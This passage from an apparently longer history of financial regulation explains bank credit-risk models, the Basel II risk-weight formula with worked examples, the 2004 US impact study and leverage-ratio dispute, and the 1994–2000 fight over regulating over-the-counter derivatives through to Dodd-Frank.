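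The episode showed that neither the bank nor its supervisor had become more suspicious of a model that produced a convenient answer. It was not a fair test of the stressed measure, because the American version of the 2009 reforms had not yet taken effect. The bank reported the breaches and the new model to the OCC, but the OCC did not ask why a growing portfolio suddenly looked half as risky. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk.

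## Bank models for loan risk

A bank can check its trading model against about 250 daily results a year. It has far less data for checking a loan model, because most borrowers repay and a recession may come only once in ten years. Supervisors understood this and at first refused to let banks' models set capital for loans.

### The assessments of 1998 and 1999

In May 1998, a Federal Reserve task force published *Credit Risk Models at Major U.S. Banking Institutions*, based on discussions with twelve banking companies and two securities firms about how they modeled loan losses. A typical large bank gave each corporate borrower an internal grade, matched the grade to a bond rating such as BBB, and took the historical default rate of BBB bonds as the borrower's chance of default. It then estimated how much it would lose in each default and how often defaults would coincide. From these estimates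 it calculated the capital it needed to keep its chance of insolvency below a target, such as 0.03% a year.

The task force found little support for many of the numbers. Good estimates would have needed records covering several recessions, but most banks had stored only a few years of data. Banks generally did not test the models against actual losses. They rarely checked how much changing an assumption would affect their estimates, and they treated those estimates as if they were certain. Some banks' estimates of risk were ten times as high as others' for virtually identical credit lines. Part of the gap came from assumptions the task force found hard to justify. Some banks assumed, for example, that a company in trouble draws on its credit line no more than a healthy one does.

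The task force also noticed that the new trading rule had opened another route for arbitrage, because banks needed much less capital for some credit risks in the trading book than for the same risks in their loans. Nine years later, UBS held its super-senior slices in the trading book.

The report still proposed using the models to guide examiners and perhaps to set capital for a few instruments that the 1988 rule handled badly, such as guarantees to securitizations. It wanted to go further in the long run because the existing rule was failing. That October, Jones and Mingo (1998), two Federal Reserve economists, called internal models "the only long-term solution on the horizon".

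The Basel Committee surveyed 20 large banks in ten countries and came to much the same view. Under the conditions in its *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999), models used to set capital had to be conceptually sound, pass tests against data, and give comparable results at different banks. The committee saw "significant hurdles" in data and testing and doubted that banks could clear them in time for the new accord. It pointed out that a test like the one for trading models would need an impractical number of years of data. Loan models would give one result a year instead of one a day, so collecting 250 results would take 250 years.

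Testing a single estimate is hard too. Suppose a bank has 200 similar borrowers and puts their chance of default at 0.5% a year when it is really 1%. The bank expects one default a year and should expect two. If defaults are independent, it will still see one default or none in about 40% of years, and so no sign of its error. If the default rate is instead 5.5% in one recession year out of ten and 0.5% in the other nine, it still averages 1%, but the bank will see one default or none in about 66% of years.

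In January 2001, 21 months after its negative assessment, the committee announced that many banks could produce robust estimates of default probabilities, and it urged large banks to start preparing at once. This history comes from Thompson (2006), *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Risk-Based Capital Standards*, a memo to the FDIC's board from its acting head of supervision. Banks' default records had grown very little in that time, but the committee had changed what it required of the models.

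### How the Basel II formula works

The accord of June 2004 was a compromise. Banks supply estimates for each borrower or pool of loans, and a formula written by the committee turns the estimates into capital. A bank therefore never has to estimate how defaults coincide, which is the hardest part. Under the "foundation" version of this internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default on its company loans. Under the "advanced" version it also estimates how much it would lose and how much the borrower would owe at the time. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula, which for company loans can be written:

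Capital per dollar lent = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

- **PD** is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, averaged over good and bad years.
- **LGD**, the loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. It is supposed to reflect a downturn.
- **R** is the correlation, the degree to which the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy. The committee fixed it by another formula, which gives 24% for the safest companies and falls toward 12% for the riskiest, with a reduction for small firms.
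- **N** is the bell-curve function that converts a threshold into a probability, and **G** is its inverse, which converts a probability into a threshold.
- **0.999** is the confidence level. It stands for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.
- The **maturity adjustment** raises capital for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. It equals (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the loan's maturity in years and b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

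In the formula, a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. Their value depends partly on the economy, which affects every borrower, and partly on the company's own luck, which averages out over thousands of loans. The N( ) term gives the borrower's chance of default in the one-in-a-thousand year. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss in that year. The formula then subtracts the average loss, PD × LGD, because the bank should already have covered it through interest and reserves.

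Here are two loans of $100 million, each with a maturity of 2.5 years and a loss of 45% on default:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Chance of default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 1.38% |
| Loss in that year | $6.31 million | $0.62 million |
| Minus the average loss | $0.45 million | $0.01 million |
| Multiplied by the maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.91 |
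| Capital | $7.39 million | $1.16 million |
| Capital under the flat 8% | $8 million | $8 million |

The results match the risk weights of 92.32% and 14.44% in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to the accord. The committee also multiplied capital for loans by 1.06 to keep the overall total up, which brings the two requirements to $7.83 million and $1.22 million. The requirement for the riskier loan hardly changed. Banks had been moving loans like the safer one off their books for ten years, and it now needed about a seventh as much capital as before.

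That removed much of the reason for arbitrage, but a bank could now lower its requirement by changing an estimate. If it decides that the riskier borrower has a 0.5% chance of default and that it would lose 30% in a default instead of 45%, its required capital falls from $7.39 million to $3.71 million. An examiner would find it hard to prove either change wrong.

The committee wanted the formula to set the capital for a loan from that loan alone, so that banks and supervisors in many countries could apply it. This required assuming that every bank has a great many small loans and that they all depend on one economy. A bank that lent only to property developers in one state therefore needed the same capital under the formula as a bank with equally risky borrowers spread around the world. The committee left such cases to supervisors, who could ask for more capital.

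The correlations, too, were only partly based on measurement. For consumer loans, the committee worked backward to find correlations that would reproduce past losses and the capital that large banks already allocated. Thompson explains in her memo that officials chose the correlations knowing what capital each would produce, and that "a long multi-country negotiating process" helped shape them. She saw no strong basis for believing that the result would hold a bank's risk of failure to one in a thousand, even if every estimate were right. The committee itself described the 99.9% standard partly as a margin for errors in the estimates.

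### The impact study of 2004

Before adopting Basel II, American supervisors tested it with 26 institutions, which began calculating how much capital they would need under the new rules in October 2004. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reported that required capital would fall by 15.5% in total and by 26% at the median institution. Required core capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity and published reserves, would fall by 31% at the median institution.

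| Type of lending | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Home equity lines of credit | −74% |
| Other home mortgages | −61% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −22% |
| Credit cards | +66% |
| All, before counting loan-loss reserves | −12.5% |

The deepest cuts in required capital were in home lending, which set off the crisis three years later. The formula could have produced high requirements for it. With a 5% chance of default and a 50% loss, $100 million of mortgages needs $13.2 million of capital, more than three times the $4 million under the old rule. With a 0.5% chance of default and a 20% loss, which is closer to what the banks entered, it needs $1.25 million. The accord required banks to use at least five years of data that included a downturn, and loss figures that reflected downturn conditions. Only a handful of the institutions had allowed for a downturn in their loss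 figures, and many had less than five years of data.

The agencies then compared the estimates that different banks gave for similar loans. Seven banks supplied risk weights for new adjustable-rate mortgages to borrowers with a credit score of 660 who had borrowed 80% of the home's value. The weights ranged from under 1% to 74%. On $100 million of these mortgages, one bank would have needed less than $80,000 of capital and another $5.9 million. Six banks had lent to the same large companies as members of the same lending groups, so their loans were identical. Average risk weights at five of these banks ranged from 30% lower to 190% higher than at the sixth. If the sixth bank needed $4 million of capital, the others would have needed between $2.8 million and $11.6 million.

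Supervisors had reasons to doubt some of these results. The banks had done the study on a best-efforts basis, before any final rule existed and without examiners checking their work. The economy was healthy in 2004, and the agencies estimated that requirements for some kinds of loans could change by 20% or more between boom and recession. Some errors made requirements look too high. Few banks had systems that could count the collateral and guarantees that would have lowered their requirements. The FDIC calculated that the banks' expected losses were more than double their actual losses over the previous ten years, and about 30% above those over the previous twenty. The agencies concluded that they could not tell whether a finished system would require more or less capital than the study showed.

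The differences between banks were harder to dismiss. Some arose because banks had broken the proposed rules, but others came from choices the rules allowed, such as which years of data to use. Thompson wrote that supervisors would have to either accept large differences for similar loans or dictate the estimates, which would defeat the purpose of using the banks' own. The committee had made comparable results a condition in 1999, and five years later the banks' estimates did not meet it.

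### The dispute over the leverage ratio

The study intensified an argument about the leverage ratio, the older American rule that does not use risk weights. An American bank needed core capital of at least 5% of its total assets to count as well capitalized. Taken literally, the study's results would have let 20 of the 26 institutions operate with less than 3%, and ten of them with less than 2%. At that level, a company with $100 billion of assets would have held under $2 billion of core capital, and a 2% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped it out.

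If Basel II measured risk accurately, the leverage ratio was a nuisance, because it requires as much capital for Treasury bonds as for subprime loans and so gives banks a reason to prefer the loans. Federal Reserve officials expected it to be dropped. Herring (2007), in a set of lecture slides, quotes Governor Susan Bies as saying in March 2005 that the ratio "down the road has got to disappear", and notes that Greenspan had said it could be phased out. Large banks hoped for this, which gave them one reason to support Basel II.

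Donald Powell, the FDIC's chairman, answered within weeks in a speech summarized by the FDIC (2005). He argued that Basel II left out some risks, such as interest rate risk, and that every model is unreliable about extreme losses. He added that the estimates fed into the formula would come from human judgment, and that a big bank's failure harms people whom the bank ignores when it decides how much capital it wants. The FDIC had its own stake in the matter because it pays insured depositors when a bank fails.

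In September 2005 the four agencies agreed to go ahead with the new rule but add safeguards. They would keep the leverage ratio and delay the start by a year. Each bank would first calculate its capital both ways for at least four quarters while still following the old rule. After that, its requirement could not fall below 95% of the old figure, then 90%, then 85%, with each stage lasting at least a year. A bank that needed $10 billion under the old rule and $7 billion under the new one would have to hold $9.5 billion, then $9 billion, then $8.5 billion. Once the last floor expired, it could go down to $7 billion, unless the leverage ratio required more. If total required capital across the banks fell by 10% or more, not counting the effect of these floors, the agencies would change the formulas.

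In *Interagency Proposal Regarding the Basel Capital Accord*, Sheila Bair (2006), who took over the FDIC that year, asked the Basel Committee to consider an international leverage ratio. In a speech the following February, Bair (2007) said she was very concerned about what would happen "when the floors come off". She said big banks outside the United States commonly had debts of 30 to 50 times their core capital, compared with less than 20 times for American banks. Other countries' supervisors told her they could ask individual banks for more capital if the formula produced too little, but she thought supervisors would be in a weak position to do so if the rules themselves did not require enough.

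Some banks were losing interest in the advanced method too. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual jointly asked to use Basel II's simpler method, with fixed risk weights, as banks in other countries could. The floors and the leverage ratio limited how much capital the advanced method could save, so the banks probably doubted it was worth the expense. The FDIC's staff saw merit in the request because the simpler method was cheaper and its effect on capital easier to predict. The GAO's *Risk-Based Capital* found that large banks still objected to the leverage ratio in September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed.

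Bair was right about the formulas, but the leverage ratio gave limited protection. It did not cover conduits that banks kept off their balance sheets, and it did not prevent Washington Mutual's failure or Citigroup's rescue. It was useful because no bank could lower its requirement by making optimistic assumptions about its loans.

### Where Basel II was in force in 2007

Basel II often takes the blame for a crisis that began before most large banks had adopted it. The accord made its simpler methods available from the end of 2006 and the advanced ones a year later. When the markets froze in August 2007, the position was:

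| Place | Capital rule for loans |
|---|---|
| United States, commercial banks | Basel I |
| United States, five big investment banks | A version of Basel II, under a voluntary SEC program |
| European Union | Basel II's simpler methods, or Basel I until the end of 2007 |
| Switzerland | Basel II available, but UBS and Credit Suisse stayed on Basel I until January 2008 |
| Japan | Basel II since March 2007, without the advanced method |
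| Canada | Basel I until November 2007 |

American supervisors issued their final rule in December 2007. It kept the floors but replaced the 10% trigger with a promise to study the results. No American bank used the formulas to set its official requirement until 2014. The losses on subprime mortgages therefore built up under Basel I, the recourse rule and the trading rule of 1996. Basel II had some indirect influence in the United States before 2014, because supervisors delayed other fixes, such as the charge for credit card securitizations, while they waited for it.

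*The Basel Accords* (Eubanks, 2006), a report for Congress, described the European Union as already carrying out Basel II while American agencies were still revising their plans. Britain's FSA approved the loan-risk models of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in June 2007. The bank expected the risk weight on its home loans to fall from 50% to about 15%, which would reduce the capital it had to hold, and within weeks it raised its dividend, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee recounted in *The run on the Rock* (2008). Depositors lined up to withdraw their money that September. The bank had run out of short-term funding, so a higher capital requirement might not have saved it, but the new rule had encouraged it to pay out money just before it got into trouble.

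Bair later went further in remarks published by the Atlantic Council. She credited the delay with keeping American banks' capital relatively high and said Basel II had caused capital to fall steadily in Europe. The timing supports only part of this, since European banks were highly leveraged well before 2007.

### How banks used their discretion

The impact study had shown that banks' estimates differed, but not whether banks had deliberately skewed them. Better evidence came once the models were in use. The Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers and published the results in July 2013. Up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights reflected real differences in what they owned. The rest came largely from differences in practice. For a bank reporting a 10% capital ratio, those differences in practice could move the figure by as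 much as two percentage points either way, though most banks were within one point. This variation was less alarming than what the American study of 2004 had found, but two points is a quarter of the 8% minimum.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied banks' motives in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using German loan records. German banks moved their loans from fixed risk weights to their own models one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so the same bank had loans under both systems. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates, but actual defaults and losses on these loans were higher. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

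In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the New York Fed repeated the 2004 comparison of loans made jointly by several banks. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same loan than banks with more capital. Honest disagreement about a borrower would not be correlated with how much each bank needed a low estimate. Neither study shows a particular bank changing a particular estimate, and an examiner looking at one bank's model at a time would have had little chance of seeing the pattern.

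### The output floor

The Basel Committee adopted an international leverage ratio of 3% after the crisis, much as Bair had proposed. In December 2017 it added a limit on the models, called the output floor. A bank now calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard weights, and must use either the model total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher. If the standard weights give $100 billion and the models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, and its minimum capital rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. The committee also set minimum values for banks' estimates and stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses on loans to large companies.

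The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, without anyone having to prove the model wrong. Banks whose loans really are safe again need more capital than their risk justifies, which gives them some reason to move those loans elsewhere. The floor also depends on sensible standard weights. The European Union began phasing it in at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

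The United States never removed the floors that worried Bair. Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act made the general capital rules a permanent minimum for the largest banks, equivalent to an output floor of 100%, so the models could raise a bank's requirement but not lower it below that level. In July 2023 the agencies proposed to stop letting banks use their own models to set capital for loans, because the results varied too much between banks with similar loans. Banks campaigned against the whole proposal, which would have raised their capital requirements, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that the agencies would rewrite it.

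## The dispute over privately traded derivatives, 1994 to 2000

The capital rules described so far applied to banks, but investment banks, insurers and hedge funds also dealt in derivatives. They traded mostly over the counter, which means directly with a trading partner instead of on an exchange. Between 1994 and 2000, Congress and four federal agencies argued over whether anyone should supervise that market as a whole, and Congress decided that nobody should.

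### The GAO's proposal and the industry's alternative

In May 1994 the GAO recommended federal supervision of the financial soundness of every major derivatives dealer. Bowsher (1994), the head of the GAO, explained why in his testimony *Financial Derivatives*. Much of the American business ran through 15 dealers that traded heavily with one another, so if one failed suddenly, the others could run short of cash, and taxpayers might end up paying for a rescue. Bowsher also testified that insurance companies' derivatives affiliates faced limited state regulation and no federal oversight, and that insurers' use of derivatives had doubled between 1990 and 1992. AIG's swap unit was an affiliate of this kind.

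The GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), the report behind the testimony, also asked the agencies to keep a central record of each big dealer's exposure to each of its trading partners. The agencies improved their own data but declined to build the record. They told the GAO that they shared information informally when needed and that a central record would be unnecessarily expensive.

The industry had already offered its own standards in July 1993, when the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers, officials and academics, published 24 recommendations on managing derivatives risk. According to American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market, study says*, only four were addressed to regulators and none dealt with minimum capital. The group's study concluded that derivatives did not appreciably aggravate risks to the financial system. Five years later, an OCC official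 still called the standards "a very solid template" in American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*.

In March 1995 six large investment banks agreed to report their 20 largest derivatives exposures to the SEC and the CFTC every quarter. The reports would use code numbers in place of customers' names and include estimates from the banks' own models of how much they could lose. The Los Angeles Times article *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) described the offer as an attempt to keep Congress from legislating. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, supported the offer and said he would not know "precisely what to ask for" in a law.

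The GAO closed its main recommendation as not implemented, noting that, in the absence of a major market catastrophe, the voluntary scheme had "replaced the urgency for congressional action". But the scheme covered only the six firms that had joined, none of them an insurer, and it gave the agencies no power to make a firm reduce its risk.

### The CFTC's 75 questions

The next attempt came from the CFTC, which enforced the Commodity Exchange Act, a law written for grain markets. The act required futures (standard contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) to trade on a regulated exchange. In 1974 Congress extended it from farm goods to almost anything, including interest rates, but did not define a futures contract. Companies then began to trade swaps. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed 6% a year on $100 million and receive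 the floating rate in return. Nobody was sure whether swaps were futures. If they were, they were illegal because they did not trade on an exchange.

In 1992 Congress let the CFTC exempt swaps without settling that question, and the CFTC did so in January 1993. The exemption covered privately negotiated swaps between banks, large companies and other sophisticated parties. It did not cover standardized swaps, or swaps handled by a clearinghouse, a firm that stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and manipulation.

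By 1998 the market had outgrown these terms. Interest rate and currency contracts covered $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, two and a half times the total at the end of 1994, although the contracts were worth only about 3% of that. Some swaps had become nearly standardized, and firms were planning clearinghouses for them. Brooksley Born, a derivatives lawyer who had chaired the CFTC since 1996, decided to review the exemption.

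The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), published on May 7 and usually called the concept release, asked the public 75 questions. These included whether dealers needed capital requirements and what these would cost, whether dealers should report their trades, whether the CFTC should permit clearinghouses, and whether a good credit rating was enough to assure customers that a dealer could pay. Some questions invited arguments for loosening the rules.

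The release proposed no rule and left every existing exemption in force. The commission promised that any new restrictions would follow another round of comment and apply only to contracts made afterward. One commissioner, Barbara Holum, dissented because she thought the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Levitt of the SEC announced "grave concerns" and questioned the CFTC's authority. On June 5 they sent Congress a bill to stop the CFTC from restricting swaps while the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the three of them and Born, studied the subject for a year. Born (1998) objected in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that the bill would prevent the CFTC from responding to a market emergency and perhaps from prosecuting fraud. The bill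 placed no such limits on the SEC or the Office of Thrift Supervision, which were both rewriting their derivatives rules.

Born was also losing support within her own commission. Three of her fellow commissioners backed the bill, and in late July the CFTC agreed not to issue new swap rules before Congress returned in 1999.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Before Congress acted, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) put the derivatives market to the test. LTCM bet that the prices of similar securities would converge, for example by buying an old Treasury bond and selling a slightly more expensive new one. The price gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to increase its returns. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets, so a 4% loss on the assets would have wiped it out. Its derivatives had a notional value of well over $1 trillion.

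In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Frightened investors bought the safest and most easily sold securities, so the gaps widened, and by late September LTCM had lost most of its capital. Each of its trading partners held collateral against its own contracts. If the fund had defaulted, they would all have sold that collateral and tried to replace their contracts at the same time, and falling prices would have hurt everyone. The New York Fed brought the main creditors together, and on September 23 a group of 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund, with no public money involved.

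The episode seemed to support Born, who had asked in May about reporting, capital and collateral. But the Treasury still urged Congress to pass a version of the bill that let the CFTC act in an emergency. It argued that reducing legal uncertainty would make the system safer. In October Congress barred the CFTC from changing its treatment of swaps until the end of March 1999. Born left office in June 1999.

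In its April 1999 report on hedge funds, the Working Group found that LTCM's creditors had known little about the fund's total position and had given it generous terms. It recommended that hedge funds disclose more, and it wanted regulators to be able to collect more information from the unregulated affiliates of securities firms. The six firms' voluntary reports were little help with a fund like LTCM because they ranked trading partners by what each one owed, and a fund that posts collateral every day as prices move may owe little until it fails.

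In November 1999 the Working Group, with a new CFTC chairman, William Rainer, unanimously recommended that Congress take most financial swaps between professionals out of the Commodity Exchange Act. It also recommended permitting regulated clearinghouses and leaving the CFTC in charge of swaps on goods in limited supply, which manipulators could corner. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000, followed the recommendations on financial swaps and clearinghouses but, against the group's advice, exempted much private energy trading. It did not give regulators the extra powers to obtain information that the April report had recommended.

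### The argument from legal certainty

The most technical of the arguments against the CFTC was also the best. Treasury Under Secretary John Hawke set it out for a House committee on July 24, 1998. It went roughly like this:

1. The CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures or options.
2. A 1982 settlement between the SEC and the CFTC, written into law, banned futures on most individual securities, and the CFTC had no power to grant exemptions from that ban.
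3. So if swaps were futures, a swap on a company's shares or bonds might be illegal, and a court might refuse to enforce it.

A dealer that owed $30 million on such a swap could then ask a court to release it from paying. Credit derivatives were among the contracts at risk. Hawke argued that by asking how to regulate swaps, the CFTC implied that they were futures. The risk was real, since British courts had voided a London council's swaps a few years earlier and left the banks on the other side with losses.

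Born replied that the release did not change the status of any contract. She also quoted a 1994 letter to Congress in which the Working Group itself had said that the CFTC could always revise the conditions of its exemptions. Her staff had seen no disruption in the market, and she noted that officials from the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve could not cite any evidence of it at the July 24 hearing. Hawke had cited reports from market participants that firms were delaying or moving deals, but he had given no case of a firm refusing to pay.

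Congress had good reason to remove the doubt about whether swaps were legally valid, but it could have done so without giving up regulation. The Treasury's bill dealt with the validity of swaps on securities in one clause and restricted the CFTC in another. Hawke acknowledged that the legal problem worried even people who wanted more oversight. Ten years later, Congress put swaps under regulation and kept them enforceable. The legal doubt therefore justified a law declaring the contracts valid, which is much less than what Congress passed.

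### The argument from professional parties

Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, told the same hearing that the Commodity Exchange Act existed to prevent manipulation and protect small investors, and that neither purpose applied to privately traded derivatives. He argued that nobody could corner the market in dollars or Treasury bonds as a speculator might corner wheat before a harvest. The parties, he said, were professionals who checked each other's finances, set credit limits, took collateral and insisted that dealers have a credit rating of A or better, and they could sue a dealer who cheated them. He did support supervising dealers' soundness under banking and securities law.

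There was evidence against Greenspan's position at the time. In 1997 the GAO identified 360 large losses by derivatives users, and 209 of them, costing an estimated $3.2 billion, involved complaints about how dealers had sold the product. About half of the users in a GAO survey believed that dealers owed them some duty of care in at least some trades, while dealer groups maintained that each side was responsible for protecting its own interests. The users who lost money included companies as large as Procter & Gamble. Greenspan could answer that the injured parties did get redress. Merrill Lynch, for example, had agreed to pay Orange County, California, $400 million.

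On the day of the concept release, Greenspan remarked that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was until "we have it really tested". He later said he had "no doubt" that derivatives losses would mushroom in the next serious downturn, but he still saw no reason to question the market's stability.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed two months after Greenspan made this argument, even though its trading partners were among the most sophisticated firms on Wall Street. AIG's crisis in 2008 was stronger evidence against him. AIG had the kind of credit rating he relied on, and its customers had protected themselves with clauses that entitled them to collateral. Each clause was sensible for the firm that negotiated it, but together they drained AIG of cash in a few weeks. Greenspan's argument shows that professionals can protect themselves in individual contracts, but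 it doesn't address the GAO's 1994 concern about what happens to everyone else when one of them fails.

### The argument from competition

Swaps are easy to move because two firms can sign the same contract in London as in New York. Hawke cited the dealers' trade association, which had told Congress that "large segments of U.S. swap activity moved offshore" when the CFTC considered regulating swaps in the 1980s. The OCC (1998) warned at the hearing that changing the regulatory regime could drive transactions out of the country, and Lindsey (1998) made a similar argument on behalf of the SEC. If swaps had moved abroad, American regulators would have been unable to monitor the business, and American customers might have lost a useful tool.

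In 1998, the evidence that business was leaving the United States was thin. Hawke himself called some of it anecdotal. The evidence included a software company that had chosen Britain and dealers who had pulled back from selling customized contracts to farm businesses. CFTC staff were surveying the derivatives laws of 16 foreign jurisdictions but did not finish until March 1999, five months after Congress imposed the moratorium.

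The crisis exposed a weakness in the argument that regulation would drive derivatives trading abroad. AIG's swap unit already did its business from London, and the American government still rescued the company. Keeping trades in the United States was worth less than it seemed if the country bore the losses anyway. But the prediction that trading would move was reasonable. When the United States introduced new trading rules in 2013, European dealers sharply reduced their trading of euro interest rate swaps with American dealers. Regulation was easier by then because G20 leaders had agreed in 2009 to require clearing and reporting of derivatives, which left fewer places for trading to move.

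### The argument from jurisdiction

The last objection was that the CFTC was the wrong agency to regulate swaps and had the wrong law for the job. Bank supervisors already oversaw the banks that dominated the market, and Congress had deliberately left open whether swaps were futures. Hawke concluded that only Congress should decide on a new regime, after all the agencies had studied the question. That process was reasonable, and the CFTC's law did fit swaps badly.

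Born had Rubin's written refusal of an earlier study, which made the proposal look less sincere. In 1997 the GAO had recommended a joint study of dealers' sales practices. Rubin declined in March 1998 on behalf of the Working Group, writing that the group had no budget of its own and that each agency should decide its own role. Three months later, he and two colleagues proposed that the same group carry out a much larger study and that the CFTC take no action in the meantime.

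No better-placed agency then took the job, which counts against the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* reports that neither the CFTC nor any other agency exercised comprehensive oversight of the private market. The 2000 Act did not change that. Bank supervisors kept their authority over banks, but the insurers' affiliates that the GAO had flagged in 1994 remained outside any regime designed for derivatives.

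### What the Act changed

The 2000 Act partly deregulated credit default swaps, which critics often say caused the crisis. Daily practice changed little, because the CFTC had exempted most swaps in 1993 and had never required capital or reports from swap dealers. But the Act turned an exemption that the agency could revise into an exclusion that only Congress could undo. It also barred the SEC from imposing reporting rules on swaps tied to securities, though the SEC could still pursue fraud.

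| | After the 1993 exemption | After the 2000 Act | After the 2010 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal rules for financial swaps between professionals | CFTC could write them, though others disputed its authority | Barred | CFTC and SEC write them |
| Clearinghouses for swaps | Outside the exemption | Allowed | Required for many standard swaps |
| Reporting of each trade | No | No | Yes |
| Capital rules for banks' swaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
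| Capital rules for other large swap dealers | Mostly none | Mostly none | Yes |

The Act did not address subprime lending, CDO ratings, conduits or the risk weights on AAA securities. It also left AIG under the supervision of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the Congressional Oversight Panel later thought had all the power it needed.

It is also uncertain what the CFTC would have done without the Act. Born had said in 1996 that regulation of this market should be limited to fraud and manipulation, and by the summer of 1998 most of her fellow commissioners opposed new rules. The market for credit default swaps was still small, and the concept release hardly mentioned them. The Act did the most harm by preventing regulators from responding as the market grew. A reporting rule adopted in, say, 2003 would have had a fair chance of revealing that one insurer was selling hundreds of billions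 of dollars of protection and buying almost none, though regulators might not have understood the danger.

### The reversal in 2010

CFTC chairman Gary Gensler told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that both the financial system and its regulation had failed in 2008 (Gensler 2010, *Statement of Gary Gensler*). Three weeks later, the Dodd-Frank Act divided regulation of the swap market between the CFTC and the SEC, giving the SEC authority over swaps tied to individual securities.

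Under Dodd-Frank, firms must send many standard swaps to a clearinghouse. If bank A sells bank B protection on $100 million of debt, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two, one with each bank. Both banks deposit cash, called initial margin, at the start and add more every day as prices move. If A fails, the clearinghouse uses A's deposit to replace it, then draws on a fund to which all its members contribute if the deposit is not enough, so B's protection can continue. The requirement was phased in from March 2013, starting with common interest rate swaps and swaps on credit indexes. Companies that use swaps to hedge business risks can generally opt out.

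Clearing would not have covered the contracts that ruined AIG, because a swap on one slice of one CDO is too unusual for a clearinghouse to price every day. Other parts of the law do cover such contracts. Dealers and other very large participants must register and meet capital requirements, and one side of every swap, usually the dealer, must report it to a central database, much like the record the GAO had asked for in 1994. Rules phased in from 2016 also require big financial firms to post initial margin on swaps that they do not clear. Under those rules, a seller in AIG's position would have had to put up cash with each contract, so the business would have looked expensive from the start instead of nearly free.

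Clearing moves risk as well as reducing it. The CFTC's 1998 release had already noted that a clearinghouse concentrates risk in one place and may need closer oversight than any single firm in an uncleared market.

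## Reassurances and warnings, 2003 to 2007

After Congress removed most swaps between professionals from regulators' authority, the safety of the credit derivatives market depended largely on whether its users could protect themselves. Most senior officials thought they could. Alan Greenspan explained why most fully in a speech to a banking conference in Chicago on May 5, 2005.

### Greenspan's case

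Greenspan (2005), in *Risk Transfer and Financial Stability*, argued that derivatives had made the largest banks more resilient by letting them separate the risks in their loans, measure each one and sell those they did not want. A bank that had lent too much to one telephone company, for example, could buy protection against its default and keep the customer. Greenspan thought this was a key reason why the big banks had come through the recession and the wave of corporate defaults of 2001 and 2002 so well.

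He also thought that much of the risk was moving to safer places. Asset managers were passing it on to institutions such as pension funds, which borrow much less than banks do. Suppose a $100 million portfolio loses $5 million. A bank that funded it with $8 million of capital and borrowed the rest has lost nearly two-thirds of that capital, and its lenders may panic. A pension fund with no debt has lost 5% of its capital and faces no risk of a lender panic.

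Some critics worried that risk was moving from regulated banks to hedge funds and other firms with little or no supervision. Greenspan replied that such firms generally faced more effective discipline than banks, because their trading partners kept them in check, as he had told Congress in 1998. He called this private regulation and said it had generally proved "far better at constraining excessive risk-taking than has government regulation", except where a government guarantee made lenders careless.

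Greenspan gave some evidence against this view. Long-Term Capital Management had grown so large because its trading partners, perhaps awed by its managers' reputations, had failed to control their risk. A recent Federal Reserve review had found that competition was pushing banks to accept smaller deposits from hedge funds in some markets. Greenspan conceded that some new products had not faced a real test and that past market behavior was "not an infallible guide to the future". But he wanted the firms to fix these problems, with encouragement from supervisors.

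Greenspan's most important admission was that the available data did not show who held the risk outside the banks or how well they could manage it. Officials needed to know both to tell whether risk had piled up there. Regulators mostly had face values, which can mislead badly. He estimated that a dollar of the bottom slice of a CDO could carry 30 or 40 times as much risk as a dollar of the senior slice. He turned for reassurance to a study by the Joint Forum, a committee of banking, securities and insurance supervisors.

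### How the Joint Forum looked for hidden concentrations

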